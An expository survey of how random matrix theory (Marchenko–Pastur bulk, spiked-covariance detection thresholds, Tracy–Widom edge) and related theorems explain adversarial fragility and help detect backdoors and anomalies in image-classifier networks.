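# Random matrix theory and spectral methods for defending neural networks against adversarial inputs, backdoors and anomalies

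## What can the eigenvalues of a large matrix reveal about a neural network?

Random matrix theory is the mathematical study of large matrices with random entries. Most of its results concern eigenvalues, numbers that measure how much a matrix stretches vectors along special directions. Although the individual entries are unpredictable, a short formula describes the overall shape of the spectrum, the full set of eigenvalues. The physicist Eugene Wigner used this regularity in the 1950s to model the energy levels of heavy atomic nuclei, and statisticians later found it in data tables with very many columns.

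Neural networks consist largely of matrices too. A network passes its input, such as an image, through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of learned numbers, called the weights, then applies a simple function to the result. The vector a layer produces for one input is that layer's activation.

Researchers who want to protect networks from tampering use random matrix theory because it can predict the range of eigenvalues that pure noise produces. An eigenvalue outside that range is evidence of something other than noise, which could be an attacker's work or ordinary structure that the network learned from honest data. Telling these apart is much harder than noticing that an eigenvalue is out of range.

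Methods that use eigenvalues or singular values are called "spectral". In image processing, the word often refers to frequencies, which describe the mix of broad shading and fine texture in a picture. Papers on image classifiers use it in both senses.

### Eigenvalues and singular values in two dimensions

For the four points (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), each coordinate averages zero and has a variance (here, its average squared value) of 2.5. Their covariance, the average product of the two coordinates, is 1.5. It is positive because the two points farthest from the centre have coordinates of the same sign. The covariance matrix has the variances on its diagonal and the covariance in the other two places.

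Multiplying the vector (1, 1) by this matrix gives (4, 4), which points the same way and is four times as long. Multiplying (1, −1) gives (1, −1) back. The matrix therefore has eigenvectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 4 and 1. Each eigenvalue of a covariance matrix is the variance of the data along its eigenvector, so the cloud of four points is long in the direction (1, 1) and narrow in the direction (1, −1).

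Eigenvalues are less useful for matrices that are not symmetric, and a matrix that is not square has none. Singular values are useful in both cases. A two-by-two matrix turns the circle of all vectors of length 1 into an ellipse, and its singular values are the distances from the ellipse's centre to its farthest and nearest points. The shear that sends (x, y) to (x + y, y) has singular values of about 1.62 and 0.62, so it lengthens some vectors by about 62%, even though both its eigenvalues equal 1. Measuring how much a layer can amplify a small disturbance therefore requires its singular values.

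For a table of data, singular values and eigenvalues are nearly the same thing. If we write the four points as a table with four rows and two columns, its singular values are 4 and 2. Squaring them and dividing by the number of points gives 4 and 1, the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix.

### Weights, activations and the Jacobian

The weight matrix of a layer is the easiest matrix to obtain. Anyone with a copy of the model can compute the matrix's singular values without running the model on any data, which is convenient when the model comes from an untrusted source.

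To estimate the covariance matrix of activations, a defender runs n inputs through the network, records the activation at one layer for each input, and computes how its p coordinates vary together. The resulting p × p sample covariance matrix is only an estimate of the population covariance matrix, which the defender would get from an unlimited supply of inputs. The two can look very different.

The Jacobian is the matrix of output changes per input change. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i moves when input coordinate j moves, so the matrix describes how the network responds to small disturbances of one particular input. A largest singular value of 50 means that a nudge of length 0.01, in the worst direction, moves the output by about 0.5. For a network of L layers the standard form, as given in *A Unified Matrix-Spectral Framework for Stability and Interpretability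 in Deep Learning* (2026), is

J = W_L D_{L−1} W_{L−1} ⋯ D_1 W_1

where the W's are the weight matrices and each D is a diagonal matrix of slopes, one for each coordinate of a layer. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers by zero. Its slope is either 1 or 0, so each D just switches some coordinates off. Which ones it switches off depends on the input, and this is why the Jacobian differs from one input to the next.

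Random matrix theory is useful for studying Jacobians before training starts, when the weights are random. Earlier work found that the Jacobian's largest singular value grows or shrinks exponentially with the number of layers unless each weight has a variance of 2 divided by the layer's width. The 2 compensates for ReLU setting about half of the coordinates to zero. In *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks*, Dadoun, Hayou and colleagues (2025) proved that this critical case extends beyond independent Gaussian weights. In the limit of large width, networks with weakly correlated weights, or with many weights deleted and the rest suitably rescaled, have the same largest singular value. The proof treats whether each ReLU is on or off as a coin flip independent of the weights, which is a reasonable approximation before training but is bound to become less accurate as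 the network trains.

After training, however, a few singular values of the Jacobian are often much larger than the rest, according to 2019 experiments by Oymak and colleagues cited in *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (2026). Such a network is far more sensitive to changes along a few input directions than along the others.

### Adversarial examples, backdoors and unfamiliar inputs

Defenders use these matrices against several problems that are easy to confuse, because all of them end with a network giving a bad answer.

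An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the network's output changes. For example, an attacker might alter each pixel in a photograph of a cat by an amount too small for a person to notice, so that the network classifies it as a toaster. The attacker does not change the model. Because a tiny change in the input produces a large change in the output, the Jacobian is a natural place to look for the weakness.

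In a backdoor attack, the attacker intervenes earlier and plants hidden behaviour in the model. The network behaves normally unless the input contains a trigger, such as a small yellow square in the corner of an image, in which case it gives the answer the attacker chose. Attackers often plant a backdoor by adding the trigger to some training images and changing their labels, so that anyone who trains on those images produces a compromised network. The attack might leave traces in the covariance of the activations the training set produces, or in the trained weights.

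An out-of-distribution input differs from the training data without any attacker being involved. For example, a classifier trained on chest X-rays might receive an X-ray of a knee, or mud might cover part of a car's camera. The network still answers, often confidently, and its activations may shift into directions that the training data hardly used.

Success at detecting unfamiliar inputs is weak evidence that a test will detect adversarial examples or backdoors. Unfamiliar inputs aren't designed to evade the test, whereas an attacker may have read about it and adjusted the attack accordingly.

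### The spectrum of pure noise

Suppose the activations at some layer were pure noise, with p independent coordinates that each have mean zero and variance σ². The population covariance matrix would be σ² times the identity, so all its eigenvalues would equal σ². The eigenvalues of a sample covariance matrix computed from n observations cluster tightly around σ² when n is much larger than p. When p is a sizeable fraction of n, they spread out, and collecting more data does not help if p grows in proportion to n.

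Marchenko and Pastur (1967), in *Distribution of Eigenvalues for Some Sets of Random Matrices*, worked out the limiting shape, starting from a problem about the energy levels of disordered materials. Write c = p/n for the aspect ratio, the dimension of the vectors divided by the number of samples. As p and n grow with c fixed, the eigenvalues fill the interval

from σ²(1 − √c)² to σ²(1 + √c)²

and their density at a point x inside it is √((b − x)(x − a)) / (2πcσ²x), where a and b are the two ends. This is the Marchenko–Pastur law. (The 1967 paper uses the letter c for the inverse ratio, samples over dimension, which is a trap for anyone copying formulas.) The interval is the bulk, and its upper end is the bulk edge. If p is larger than n, then p − n further eigenvalues are exactly zero, because n vectors cannot span more than n directions. In a review of the field, Johnstone and Paul (2018),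 in *PCA in High Dimensions*, note that the statistician Charles Stein found the equal-variance case independently and taught it in a Stanford course in 1966, without publishing it.

Noise alone spreads the eigenvalues of a sample covariance matrix because small errors in its many entries add up. Two independent coordinates with variance σ² have a true covariance of zero, but their measured covariance over n samples is typically off by about σ²/√n. With σ² = 1 and n = 4,000, that error is 0.016. If there are p = 1,000 coordinates, every row of the matrix contains 999 of these errors, and their squares add up to about p/n, or 0.25. This sum, averaged over the rows, equals the average squared distance of the eigenvalues from their true value of 1. The eigenvalues therefore have a standard deviation of about 0.5, even though every entry of the matrix is accurate to within a few hundredths.

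A geometric argument leads to the same conclusion. The top eigenvector is the direction along which this particular sample varies most. A thousand-dimensional space has so many directions that the noise will always line up along one of them by chance.

Johnstone (2001), in *On the Distribution of the Largest Eigenvalue in Principal Components Analysis*, gives an extreme example of how widely sample eigenvalues can spread in data with no structure. In one random draw of ten samples of ten independent variables, all with variance 1, the largest sample eigenvalue was 3.07 and the smallest was 0.003, a ratio of about a thousand.

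The spread is wide, but the place where it stops is remarkably sharp. Johnstone proved that the largest eigenvalue of a pure-noise matrix, suitably centred and scaled, follows the Tracy–Widom distribution, a lopsided bell curve with mean −1.21, standard deviation 1.27 and a longer tail on the right. For σ² = 1, the largest eigenvalue is approximately

(1 + √c)² + n^(−2/3) · (1 + √c)^(4/3) · c^(−1/6) · TW

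where TW is a random draw from that distribution. With p = 1,000 and n = 4,000 the bulk edge is at 2.25 and the factor in front of TW is 0.0086. The top eigenvalue therefore lands at about 2.24, give or take 0.011, and only one pure-noise matrix in a hundred produces an eigenvalue above 2.267. An alarm set at that level would have a false alarm rate of 1%, as long as the background really is noise of this kind. The formula does not need huge matrices, either. Johnstone simulated 10,000 matrices of size 10 × 10, and 99.1% of them fell below the point where the theory puts 99%.

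Johnstone also tried the law on real data, 162 recordings of a speech sound by about 50 men, each recording described by 256 numbers. Only three eigenvalues stood out by eye, but the fourth was 3,447, well above the 99% limit of 1,768 for noise, and the same test flagged every eigenvalue down to the twelfth. The law is sensitive, but using it to detect attacks could raise false alarms, because all twelve of those directions came from ordinary speech. An eigenvalue past the edge shows only that the data are not noise of equal variance in every direction.

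The Marchenko-Pastur law also applies to weights. If an N × M weight matrix had independent entries of variance σ², its largest singular value would be about σ(√N + √M). In *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution*, Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues (2026) fitted the law to layers of a trained image classifier, ViT-B/16, to decide which weights to delete. The fitted bulk contained 99.73% of the spectrum in one weight matrix but only 73% in another from the same network. They treat each trained matrix as a random part plus a structured part that occupies few directions, and they call this a modelling device. In *SETOL*, a theory of what training does to layer spectra, Martin and Hinrichs (2025) write that trained weights are "clearly not simply random matrices", since they encode correlations from the training data. The law does not fit some trained layers at all.

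### When a signal escapes the noise

A defender wants to know how strong a hidden signal must be before it can be detected. Johnstone's 2001 paper made this question answerable by introducing the spiked covariance model. With σ² = 1, the data in this model have variance 1 in every direction, plus extra variance θ along a single direction. That direction is called the spike, and θ is its strength. The population covariance matrix then has one eigenvalue equal to 1 + θ, and all the others equal 1.

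A group of tampered examples could produce a spike like this. If a fraction ε of the activations shift by a distance d in the same direction, the variance along that direction rises by ε(1 − ε)d². For example, if 40 of 4,000 activations shift by 10 units, the increase is θ = 0.99.

One might expect the top sample eigenvalue to rise gradually as θ increases from zero. In fact it does nothing at all until θ passes a critical value. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, proved that the critical value is √c, which is why people call this detection threshold the BBP threshold. For θ below √c, the largest sample eigenvalue sits at the bulk edge with exactly the Tracy–Widom fluctuations it would have had with no spike there. For θ above √c, it leaves the bulk and settles at

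(1 + θ)(1 + c/θ).

Their proof covers complex-valued Gaussian data, and they conjectured the same threshold for real-valued data. Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, proved the threshold and the formula for both real and complex data, without assuming that the data are Gaussian.

The eigenvector goes through a transition of its own, which Paul (2007), in *Asymptotics of Sample Eigenstructure for a Large Dimensional Spiked Covariance Model*, analysed for real Gaussian data. Call the squared cosine between the top sample eigenvector and the true spike direction the alignment, so that 1 is a perfect match and 0 means a right angle. Below the threshold the alignment tends to 0, and the top eigenvector carries no information about where the spike is. Above the threshold it tends to

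(1 − c/θ²) / (1 + c/θ).

In the earlier example with p = 1,000 coordinates and n = 4,000 inputs, c = 0.25, the bulk runs from 0.25 to 2.25, and the detection threshold is θ = 0.5.

| Spike strength θ | True variance along the spike | Largest sample eigenvalue | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 2.25 (the bulk edge) | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.27 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.38 | 0.83 |
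| 4 | 5 | 5.31 | 0.93 |

A spike of strength 1 is easy to detect but harder to locate. Its eigenvalue of 2.5 fluctuates by only about 0.04, so it lies about six standard deviations above the 1% alarm level of 2.267. But the alignment of 0.6 means that the estimated direction is 39 degrees away from the true one. A defender who deletes the estimated direction from the activations will leave 40% of the spike's variance in place.

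This test can't detect the spike of strength 0.4, even though the spike raises the variance in its direction by 40%. If the defender knew that direction in advance, 4,000 samples would be enough to detect the extra variance at about eighteen standard errors. Without knowing it, the defender has to search all thousand dimensions, and pure noise has a sample variance of 2.25 in some directions, so the spike doesn't stand out.

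A direction can be detectable even when its true variance lies inside the range of eigenvalues that noise produces. In this example, the population eigenvalue at the threshold is 1 + √c, or 1.5, while the bulk edge is (1 + √c)², or 2.25. Johnstone and Paul remark that the transition point "lies buried within the bulk". A direction with a true variance of 2 is detectable because noise inflates its sample eigenvalue to 2.5, which is above the bulk edge. People sometimes misread the threshold by comparing the true variance with the bulk edge, but the first is a population value and the second describes sample values.

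Multiplying out the formula gives the sample eigenvalue of a visible spike as 1 + θ + c + c/θ, where 1 + θ is the true variance and c + c/θ is the contribution of the noise. As θ shrinks, the true variance falls while c/θ grows. The total reaches its minimum at θ = √c, where it equals the bulk edge, (1 + √c)². For weaker spikes, the eigenvalue stays at the edge. The formula can't hold there, because it would absurdly give a larger eigenvalue for a weaker signal.

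These results describe the limit of infinite p and n, and at finite sizes the threshold is a little blurred. The spike of strength 0.6 is above the threshold, but its predicted eigenvalue of 2.27 is about the level that one pure noise matrix in a hundred reaches, so a test with a 1% false alarm rate would miss it about half the time. Away from the threshold the predictions are very good. Baik and Silverstein simulated data with p = 1,000 and n = 2,000 and two large population eigenvalues, 3 and 4, for which the theory predicts sample eigenvalues of 3.75 and 4.67. With Gaussian data they observed 3.78 and 4.59. With data consisting only of +1s and −1s, which is far from Gaussian, they observed 3.76 and 4.67. Even with p = 100 and n = 200, the Gaussian figures were 3.55 and 4.66. These simulations have the independent noise that the theorem requires, which a real network's activations may not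 have.

One way to detect a spike that is too weak to show is to collect more data. The threshold is √(p/n), so halving it takes four times as many inputs. With 16,000 inputs instead of 4,000, the threshold drops to 0.25 and the bulk edge falls to 1.56. The spike of strength 0.4 then appears just above the edge, at 1.62, with an alignment of 0.53. This doesn't help a defender who has only a few hundred suspicious inputs.

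The other is to use a better test. The threshold limits what the largest eigenvalue can reveal, but a weak spike also shifts the rest of the spectrum very slightly. Johnstone and Paul describe work by Onatski and colleagues on a likelihood ratio test that uses all the eigenvalues. Below the threshold, this test still does better than chance, and its probability of detecting the spike approaches 1 as θ approaches √c. At any fixed θ below √c, however, it will miss some spikes no matter how large the matrices are. A spike that involves only a few of the p coordinates can be easier to detect, because a method that looks for sparse directions has far fewer directions to search.

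## Why do tiny input changes flip a network's answer?

A network can be vulnerable to adversarial examples before it is trained. If its weight matrices are random, then for almost any input, some change about 1/√d times as long as the input flips the sign of the output. Here d is the number of input coordinates, and a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has d = 3,072, so the change is about 1.8% of the image's length. At 224 × 224 pixels, d is 150,528 and the change is about 0.26%.

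Mathematicians understand this random case fairly well, but trained networks are harder to analyze. They have one general law for trained networks, whose numerical guarantees are very weak, and exact results for models much simpler than the networks people use.

### One step along the gradient

The simplest example is a linear function f(x) = w·x, where w has length 1 and points in a random direction. Take an input with d coordinates and length √d, so that each coordinate has a typical size of 1. The output is a sum of d products with random signs, which mostly cancel, leaving about 1. An attacker can shift every coordinate slightly in the direction that lowers the output, so that the effects add up. Moving the input a distance t against w lowers the output by t, so a distance of about 1 is enough to change the sign, even though the input has length √d.

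Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that a random two-layer network behaves in nearly the same way close to any given input. Their network is

f(x) = (1/√k) · [a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + a_kψ(w_k·x)]

where k is the width of the hidden layer and ψ is the nonlinearity, such as ReLU. Each w_j is a random Gaussian vector of length about 1, and each a_j is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

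The output is the sum of k terms, each of size about 1 with a random sign, multiplied by 1/√k. The sum has size about √k, so the output has size about 1.

The gradient, which is the Jacobian of a network with a single output, also has length about 1. It is 1/√k times the sum of the vectors w_j, each multiplied by its random sign and by the slope of ψ at that neuron. With ReLU, half of the slopes are zero, and the typical output and the gradient's length are both about 0.71. If the gradient were constant, the distance to a sign change would be the size of the output divided by the gradient's length. For a wide ReLU network, this ratio is below 2 about 95% of the time.

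So the proof comes down to showing that the gradient hardly changes over a step of that length. For a smooth ψ, the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) describes how the gradient changes, and its largest singular value limits the change per unit of distance. A simple bound comes from the weight matrix W, whose rows are the w_j. By the formula for random matrices, the largest singular value of W is about 1 + √(k/d). If the second derivative of ψ never exceeds 1, the Hessian's largest singular value is then at most

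(1 + √(k/d))² / √k.

For k = d = 3,072 this is 0.07, so a step of length 1 flips the sign but changes the gradient by at most about a tenth of the gradient's length.

This simple bound becomes useless when the width reaches about d². Bubeck and colleagues avoided this limit by using the random signs a_j, which the simple bound ignores. In any one direction, the k contributions to the Hessian mostly cancel, leaving something of order 1/d. Checking enough directions to cover the whole sphere raises the bound to order 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. This argument proves the theorem for any width less than exponential in d.

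ReLU has no second derivative at zero, so the proof for ReLU relies instead on counting the neurons that switch on or off. A step of length 1 rotates the input by about 1/√d radians. For d = 3,072, a given neuron then has about a 0.6% chance of switching, too small to change the gradient much. The proof requires the width to be between about d·log²d and about exp(d^0.24). Even with the unspecified constants set to 1, no width satisfies both conditions until d exceeds about two million.

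The phenomenon already appears at much smaller d and k. In experiments with one hidden layer and with d and k above 50, Bubeck and colleagues flipped the sign of the network's output for all 10,000 samples. They allowed steps that for d = 50 could be longer than the input itself, so the success rate alone proves little. Stronger evidence is that the average step needed stayed about constant as d grew, and so shrank relative to the input. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved similarly, though they needed larger d and k.

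For ReLU networks, Bubeck and colleagues note that an attacker can use the fixed direction a₁w₁ + … + a_kw_k instead of computing a gradient for each input. This matches the "universal" perturbations other researchers had found in practice.

### Deeper and convolutional networks

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, had already proved a version for deeper networks in which every layer is much narrower than the one before. Their proof relies on the smallest singular value of each weight matrix. A random k × d matrix with entries of variance 1/d has no singular value below about 1 − √(k/d), or about 0.68 if k is a tenth of d. They showed that the smallest singular value stays away from zero even after ReLU switches off a large share of the columns. The gradient is a product of a few such matrices, so it can't become very short anywhere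 near the input, and an attacker who keeps following it downhill eventually changes the output's sign.

They also attacked small trained networks that classified handwritten digits as odd or even. Each image had length 28, so one unit of distance is 1/√d of that length, or 3.6%. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found an adversarial example a few units away. These trained networks were therefore fragile on the same scale as random ones, to within a factor of a few.

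*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the one-step attack to deeper networks whose layers may widen as well as narrow. The proof requires the narrowest layer to have at least (Cℓ·log D)^(240ℓ) neurons, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, D is the width of the widest layer and C is a constant. For one hidden layer, C = 1 and D = 1,000, this comes to about 10²⁰¹ neurons. The theorem describes a limit, and nobody could build a network that meets its conditions as written.

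They also showed that the result fails for very deep networks. If the depth grows as a power of d, a random ReLU network computes a nearly constant function, so there is no sign change to find. The network is robust but useless, because its output barely depends on its input.

Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width, and their result also covers the infinite-width limit. The output after the attacker's step is hard to calculate because the step's direction depends on the same random weights as the output. However, the slopes at the neurons depend on W only through the vector Wx, so once that vector is fixed, they could treat the rest of W as fresh randomness and calculate the output. Their proof needs the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, whereas earlier proofs needed this in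 every direction around the input.

Results for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position of an image, came later. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) uses the rotational symmetry of random Gaussian weights. Rotating the vector of channels at every position has the same effect as rotating the weights, which leaves their distribution unchanged. Suppose that half of all rotated copies of an input give a positive output. In high dimensions, any set containing half of the rotations comes very close to nearly all the others, so a copy with the opposite sign is nearby. The proof doesn't provide a way to find that copy. The relevant dimension is also the number of channels per position, and a colour photograph has only three, which is too few for the guarantee to be meaningful.

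*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, February 2026) obtains the 1/√d scale for the full input dimension and shows that one gradient step is enough to find such a perturbation. A convolutional layer's weight matrix repeats its entries, so the usual results for independent entries don't apply to it directly. But a convolution acts on each frequency separately, which splits the matrix into one small block per frequency. Daniely and Mehalel bound the singular values of each block with standard random matrix arguments. Combining the blocks then requires the number of channels to exceed a constant times the logarithm of the number of positions. For a 224 × 224 image that logarithm is 10.8, so a three-channel photograph meets the condition only if the constant, which is unspecified, is below 0.28.

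| Theorem | Nonlinearity | Limits on width | Depth | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU | Each layer much narrower than the last | Fixed | Many small gradient steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Smooth or ReLU | Less than exponential in d; for ReLU, also above d·log²d | Two layers | One gradient step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU | No layer exponentially wider than another | Fixed | One gradient step |
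| Montanari and Wu | Nearly any continuous function | Must grow with d, no upper limit | Fixed | One gradient step |
| Daniely (convolutional) | ReLU, or odd functions such as tanh | No upper limit | Fixed for ReLU, any for odd functions | None given |
| Daniely and Mehalel (convolutional) | Smooth, so not ReLU | Channels may not grow much between layers | Fixed | One gradient step |

These theorems apply to random networks, not trained ones. A random network's answer is arbitrary, so neither the original sign nor the flipped one is a mistake. The theorems still show that fragility can come from the network alone. Earlier work had traced it to the data by proving that on certain high-dimensional distributions, every reasonable classifier has adversarial examples near most inputs. Daniely and Schacham argue that the data can't be the whole explanation, because people recognise images without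 having this problem.

### The universal law of robustness

Although training can change every weight, it can't remove this fragility if the network is too small and fits noisy labels too closely, as Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. They measure fragility by the Lipschitz constant, the most the output can change per unit of change in the input. Robustness certificates rely on the same constant.

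Rescale the inputs to have length about 1, and let the labels lie between −1 and 1. Suppose that the labels contain noise of variance σ², and that a network with P parameters fits n training examples with an average squared error of at most σ² − ε. Then, with high probability, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

(ε/σ) · √(nd/P)

up to logarithmic factors. A network with about n parameters can memorise the labels, but only with a Lipschitz constant of order √d. To bring the constant down to order 1, it needs about nd parameters.

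The proof starts with one fixed function whose Lipschitz constant is L. It assumes that the d-dimensional inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any such function stays within about L/√d of a single value on almost all of them. Gaussian data and uniform data on a sphere have this property. If each input has a random label of +1 or −1, the function can fit the labels only by moving far from that value on a good share of the inputs, and the chance of this is about exp(−d/L²) for each one. The chance of fitting n independent examples is therefore about exp(−nd/L²). Ignoring logarithms, a model with P parameters of moderate size can produce roughly exp(P) noticeably different functions. One of them is likely to fit only if P is at least nd/L², which rearranges to the law, L ≥ √(nd/P).

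For example, a data set of 50,000 images with d = 3,072 has nd ≈ 154 million. If the labels are random and the network fits them exactly, the formula gives a Lipschitz constant of about 10 for a network with 1.5 million parameters, 3.2 for one with 15 million, and 1 for one with 154 million.

These figures omit the constant in front, which matters a great deal. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) derives an explicit version of the law, with a factor of ε/512 on the right-hand side and an extra logarithmic factor attached to P. For the same 50,000 images, the guaranteed lower bound then exceeds 1 only for networks with fewer than 600 parameters. The law helps explain how robustness scales with size, but the proof guarantees almost nothing about a particular network.

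Bubeck and Sellke compared the scaling with experiments, an exercise they called "highly speculative". The MNIST data set has 60,000 images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, but the images vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. They took this effective dimension to be between 15 and 150, and predicted that a robust network would need one million to ten million parameters. In experiments by Madry and colleagues, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at three million. The older rule of thumb, one parameter per training example, gives a few tens of thousands. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, Bubeck and Sellke predicted 10 to 100 billion parameters. The networks people were training for robustness at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion.

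Unlike the theorems about random weights, the law applies to trained networks of any depth, whatever the training method. But the Lipschitz constant describes the worst point in the input space, which may be far from any real image. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit all the training data while its average squared gradient is exponentially small, so the law doesn't imply that typical inputs are vulnerable. The law also doesn't apply to a network whose training stops before it begins to fit the noise.

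Reaching nd parameters doesn't guarantee a useful model either. To show that their law is nearly the best possible, Bubeck and Sellke placed a smooth bump of the right height at each training point. High-dimensional points lie far apart, so the bumps hardly interfere, and the resulting function fits every label with a Lipschitz constant of order 1 using n(d + 1) parameters. But it outputs zero on almost every new input, so it is robust only because it has learned nothing beyond the training set.

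Bubeck and Sellke assumed weights of moderate size, and found three-layer networks with enormous weights that violate the law. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves that two-layer ReLU networks obey it whatever the size of their weights, up to one logarithmic factor. The proof concerns the kinks in the network's function, the places where a neuron switches on. Kinks on different hyperplanes can't cancel, so if the function has a small Lipschitz constant, every individual kink must be mild. The same function can therefore be written with moderate weights, even if the original ones are huge.

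The isoperimetry assumption has been harder to remove. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) covers any bounded data, but its bound loses the factor of d and is of order √(n/P). The paper also proves a bound of order n^(1/d) for any number of parameters, but with 50,000 images and d = 3,072, n^(1/d) is only 1.004. Peter's extension covers data with heavier tails and keeps the full rate, but only up to about 61 parameters per training example, counting the logarithmic factor. A robust fit needs about d parameters per example, so for most image data the network exceeds this limit well before it is large enough to be robust. The original law also uses squared error, while most classifiers train on other losses. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), Das and colleagues have extended the law to a family of losses that includes the common classification ones.

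### Kernel eigenvalues and the choice of model

The law gives a minimum size, and some models remain fragile however far they exceed it. *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli, 2023) shows this by analysing two simplified networks. Both use a fixed function to turn an input x into a long feature vector Φ(x), and training adjusts only the weights θ in the output Φ(x)·θ. The learned weights depend on the kernel matrix K, whose entry in row i and column j, Φ(x_i)·Φ(x_j), measures how similar the features of training examples i and j are.

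Eigenvalues of K close to zero are a direct source of fragility. Suppose there are only two training examples, with feature vectors of length 1 and a similarity of 0.98. The kernel matrix has eigenvalues 1.98 and 0.02, with eigenvectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). If both labels are +1, they lie along (1, 1), and the smallest weights that fit them have length about 1. If the labels are +1 and −1, they lie along (1, −1), and the weights need length 10 because the output has to change by 2 between feature vectors that are only 0.2 apart. In general, fitting a label component of length 1 along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ takes weights of length 1/√λ. Noisy labels have a component along every eigenvector, so a model that fits them exactly needs large weights wherever λ is small.

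Bombari and colleagues measured the fragility of a network f at a new test input z by its sensitivity, ‖z‖·‖∇f(z)‖. In a robust model, sensitivity stays bounded as the input dimension d grows, but in the random two-layer networks of Bubeck and colleagues it is about √d.

A random features model is a two-layer network that keeps its random first-layer weights and trains only the output layer. Bombari and colleagues proved that its sensitivity is at least of order n^(1/6), where n is the number of training examples, no matter how many neurons it has. This bound grows slowly, since a million examples give only 10 times an unknown constant. The number of neurons cancels out because adding neurons increases the overlap between the gradient at z and the features of the training data in the same proportion as the eigenvalues of K. The theorem assumes noisy labels, many more neurons than examples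 or input coordinates, and n well below d^1.5, where d is the number of input coordinates. It also assumes a smooth nonlinearity whose average slope isn't zero, such as tanh or a smoothed ReLU.

The other model, based on the neural tangent kernel, approximates a two-layer network by how its output responds to small changes in the starting weights. For this model, Bombari and colleagues found a sensitivity of at most order √(nd/P), up to a logarithm, which matches the universal law. Their result requires the nonlinearity to be an even function, such as ψ(t) = t², which excludes ReLU. It also limits the width to the order of d, while a robust model needs a width greater than n. A data set with 50,000 examples and 3,072 coordinates has far too many examples to meet both conditions.

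In both models, the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel (after centring, for random features) is of the same order as the kernel's diagonal entries, so it isn't close to zero. The random features model is still fragile. So although near-zero eigenvalues are enough to make a model that fits noise fragile, they aren't necessary.

Simulations on synthetic data, MNIST and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 were consistent with this. As the models grew, sensitivity kept falling with ψ(t) = t² but levelled off with tanh. In the neural tangent model, the tanh plateau was about ten times higher than the values for t². Nobody knows whether choosing t² would also help a deep network that learns its own features.

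### What training can trade away

Noise in the labels isn't the only thing that affects robustness. Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, removed it entirely by giving two-layer networks unlimited data. The inputs are Gaussian and the target is a quadratic function, xᵀBx plus a constant. When a network with quadratic neurons learns all its hidden weights, it ends up with the best approximation of B that its width allows. Dohmatob and Bietti proved that

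test error + squared sensitivity = 1

where the error is relative to always answering zero, and the squared sensitivity, averaged over inputs, is relative to that of the target. If a network has captured 70% of the target by this measure, its error is 0.3 and its squared sensitivity is 0.7. They found the same sum for wide random features models and, for some targets, for neural tangent models.

This trade-off is real but fairly harmless. The network becomes more sensitive as it learns because the correct answer varies with the input, and it never becomes more sensitive than the target. An adversarial example, in the usual sense, is a change that should not affect the answer.

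Dohmatob and Bietti also studied "lazy" training, in which the weights barely move from their random starting values. They concluded that the trained network keeps the fragility of its random start on top of what it learns, without any loss in test accuracy. That would link trained networks directly to the theorems about random ones, but the quadratic example doesn't establish it. In their formula, adding −½z_jw_j to each hidden vector w_j, where z_j is its output weight, cancels the starting function exactly. Training that reaches the lowest possible error should therefore remove the starting function and its sensitivity. Bombari and colleagues avoided the issue by building their network from two mirrored halves, so its output is zero before training.

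Developers who want a robust network usually train it on attacked inputs, a method called adversarial training. At each step, they look for the small change to each example that most increases the error, and then adjust the weights to reduce the error on the changed example. For a deep network the search is only approximate. For linear regression it has an exact answer, which makes the trade-off easy to calculate. If an attacker can move x by a distance r, the worst squared error on an example with label y is

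(|y − w·x| + r‖w‖)².

The attacker's contribution is proportional to the length of the weight vector, so adversarial training shrinks the weights.

Suppose that the true weights have length 1, the label noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the inputs are standard Gaussian and the attack has length r = 0.5. For d = 3,072, this attack is 0.9% of the length of a typical input. The true weights give an average squared error of 0.25 without an attack and 0.90 under attack. The weights that do best under attack are 73% as long. They reduce the error under attack to 0.79 but raise the error without an attack to 0.32. More examples or better optimisation would not remove this trade-off, because it occurs even with unlimited data and a correct linear model.

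With limited data, the learner also has to estimate the weights. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani derived exact formulas for this case in linear regression in 2020, and Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi later did the same for linear classification. Bombari and colleagues summarise the regression results as showing that having more parameters than the data require increases the error under attack. In linear regression, however, each new parameter comes with a new input coordinate, which the attacker can also change.

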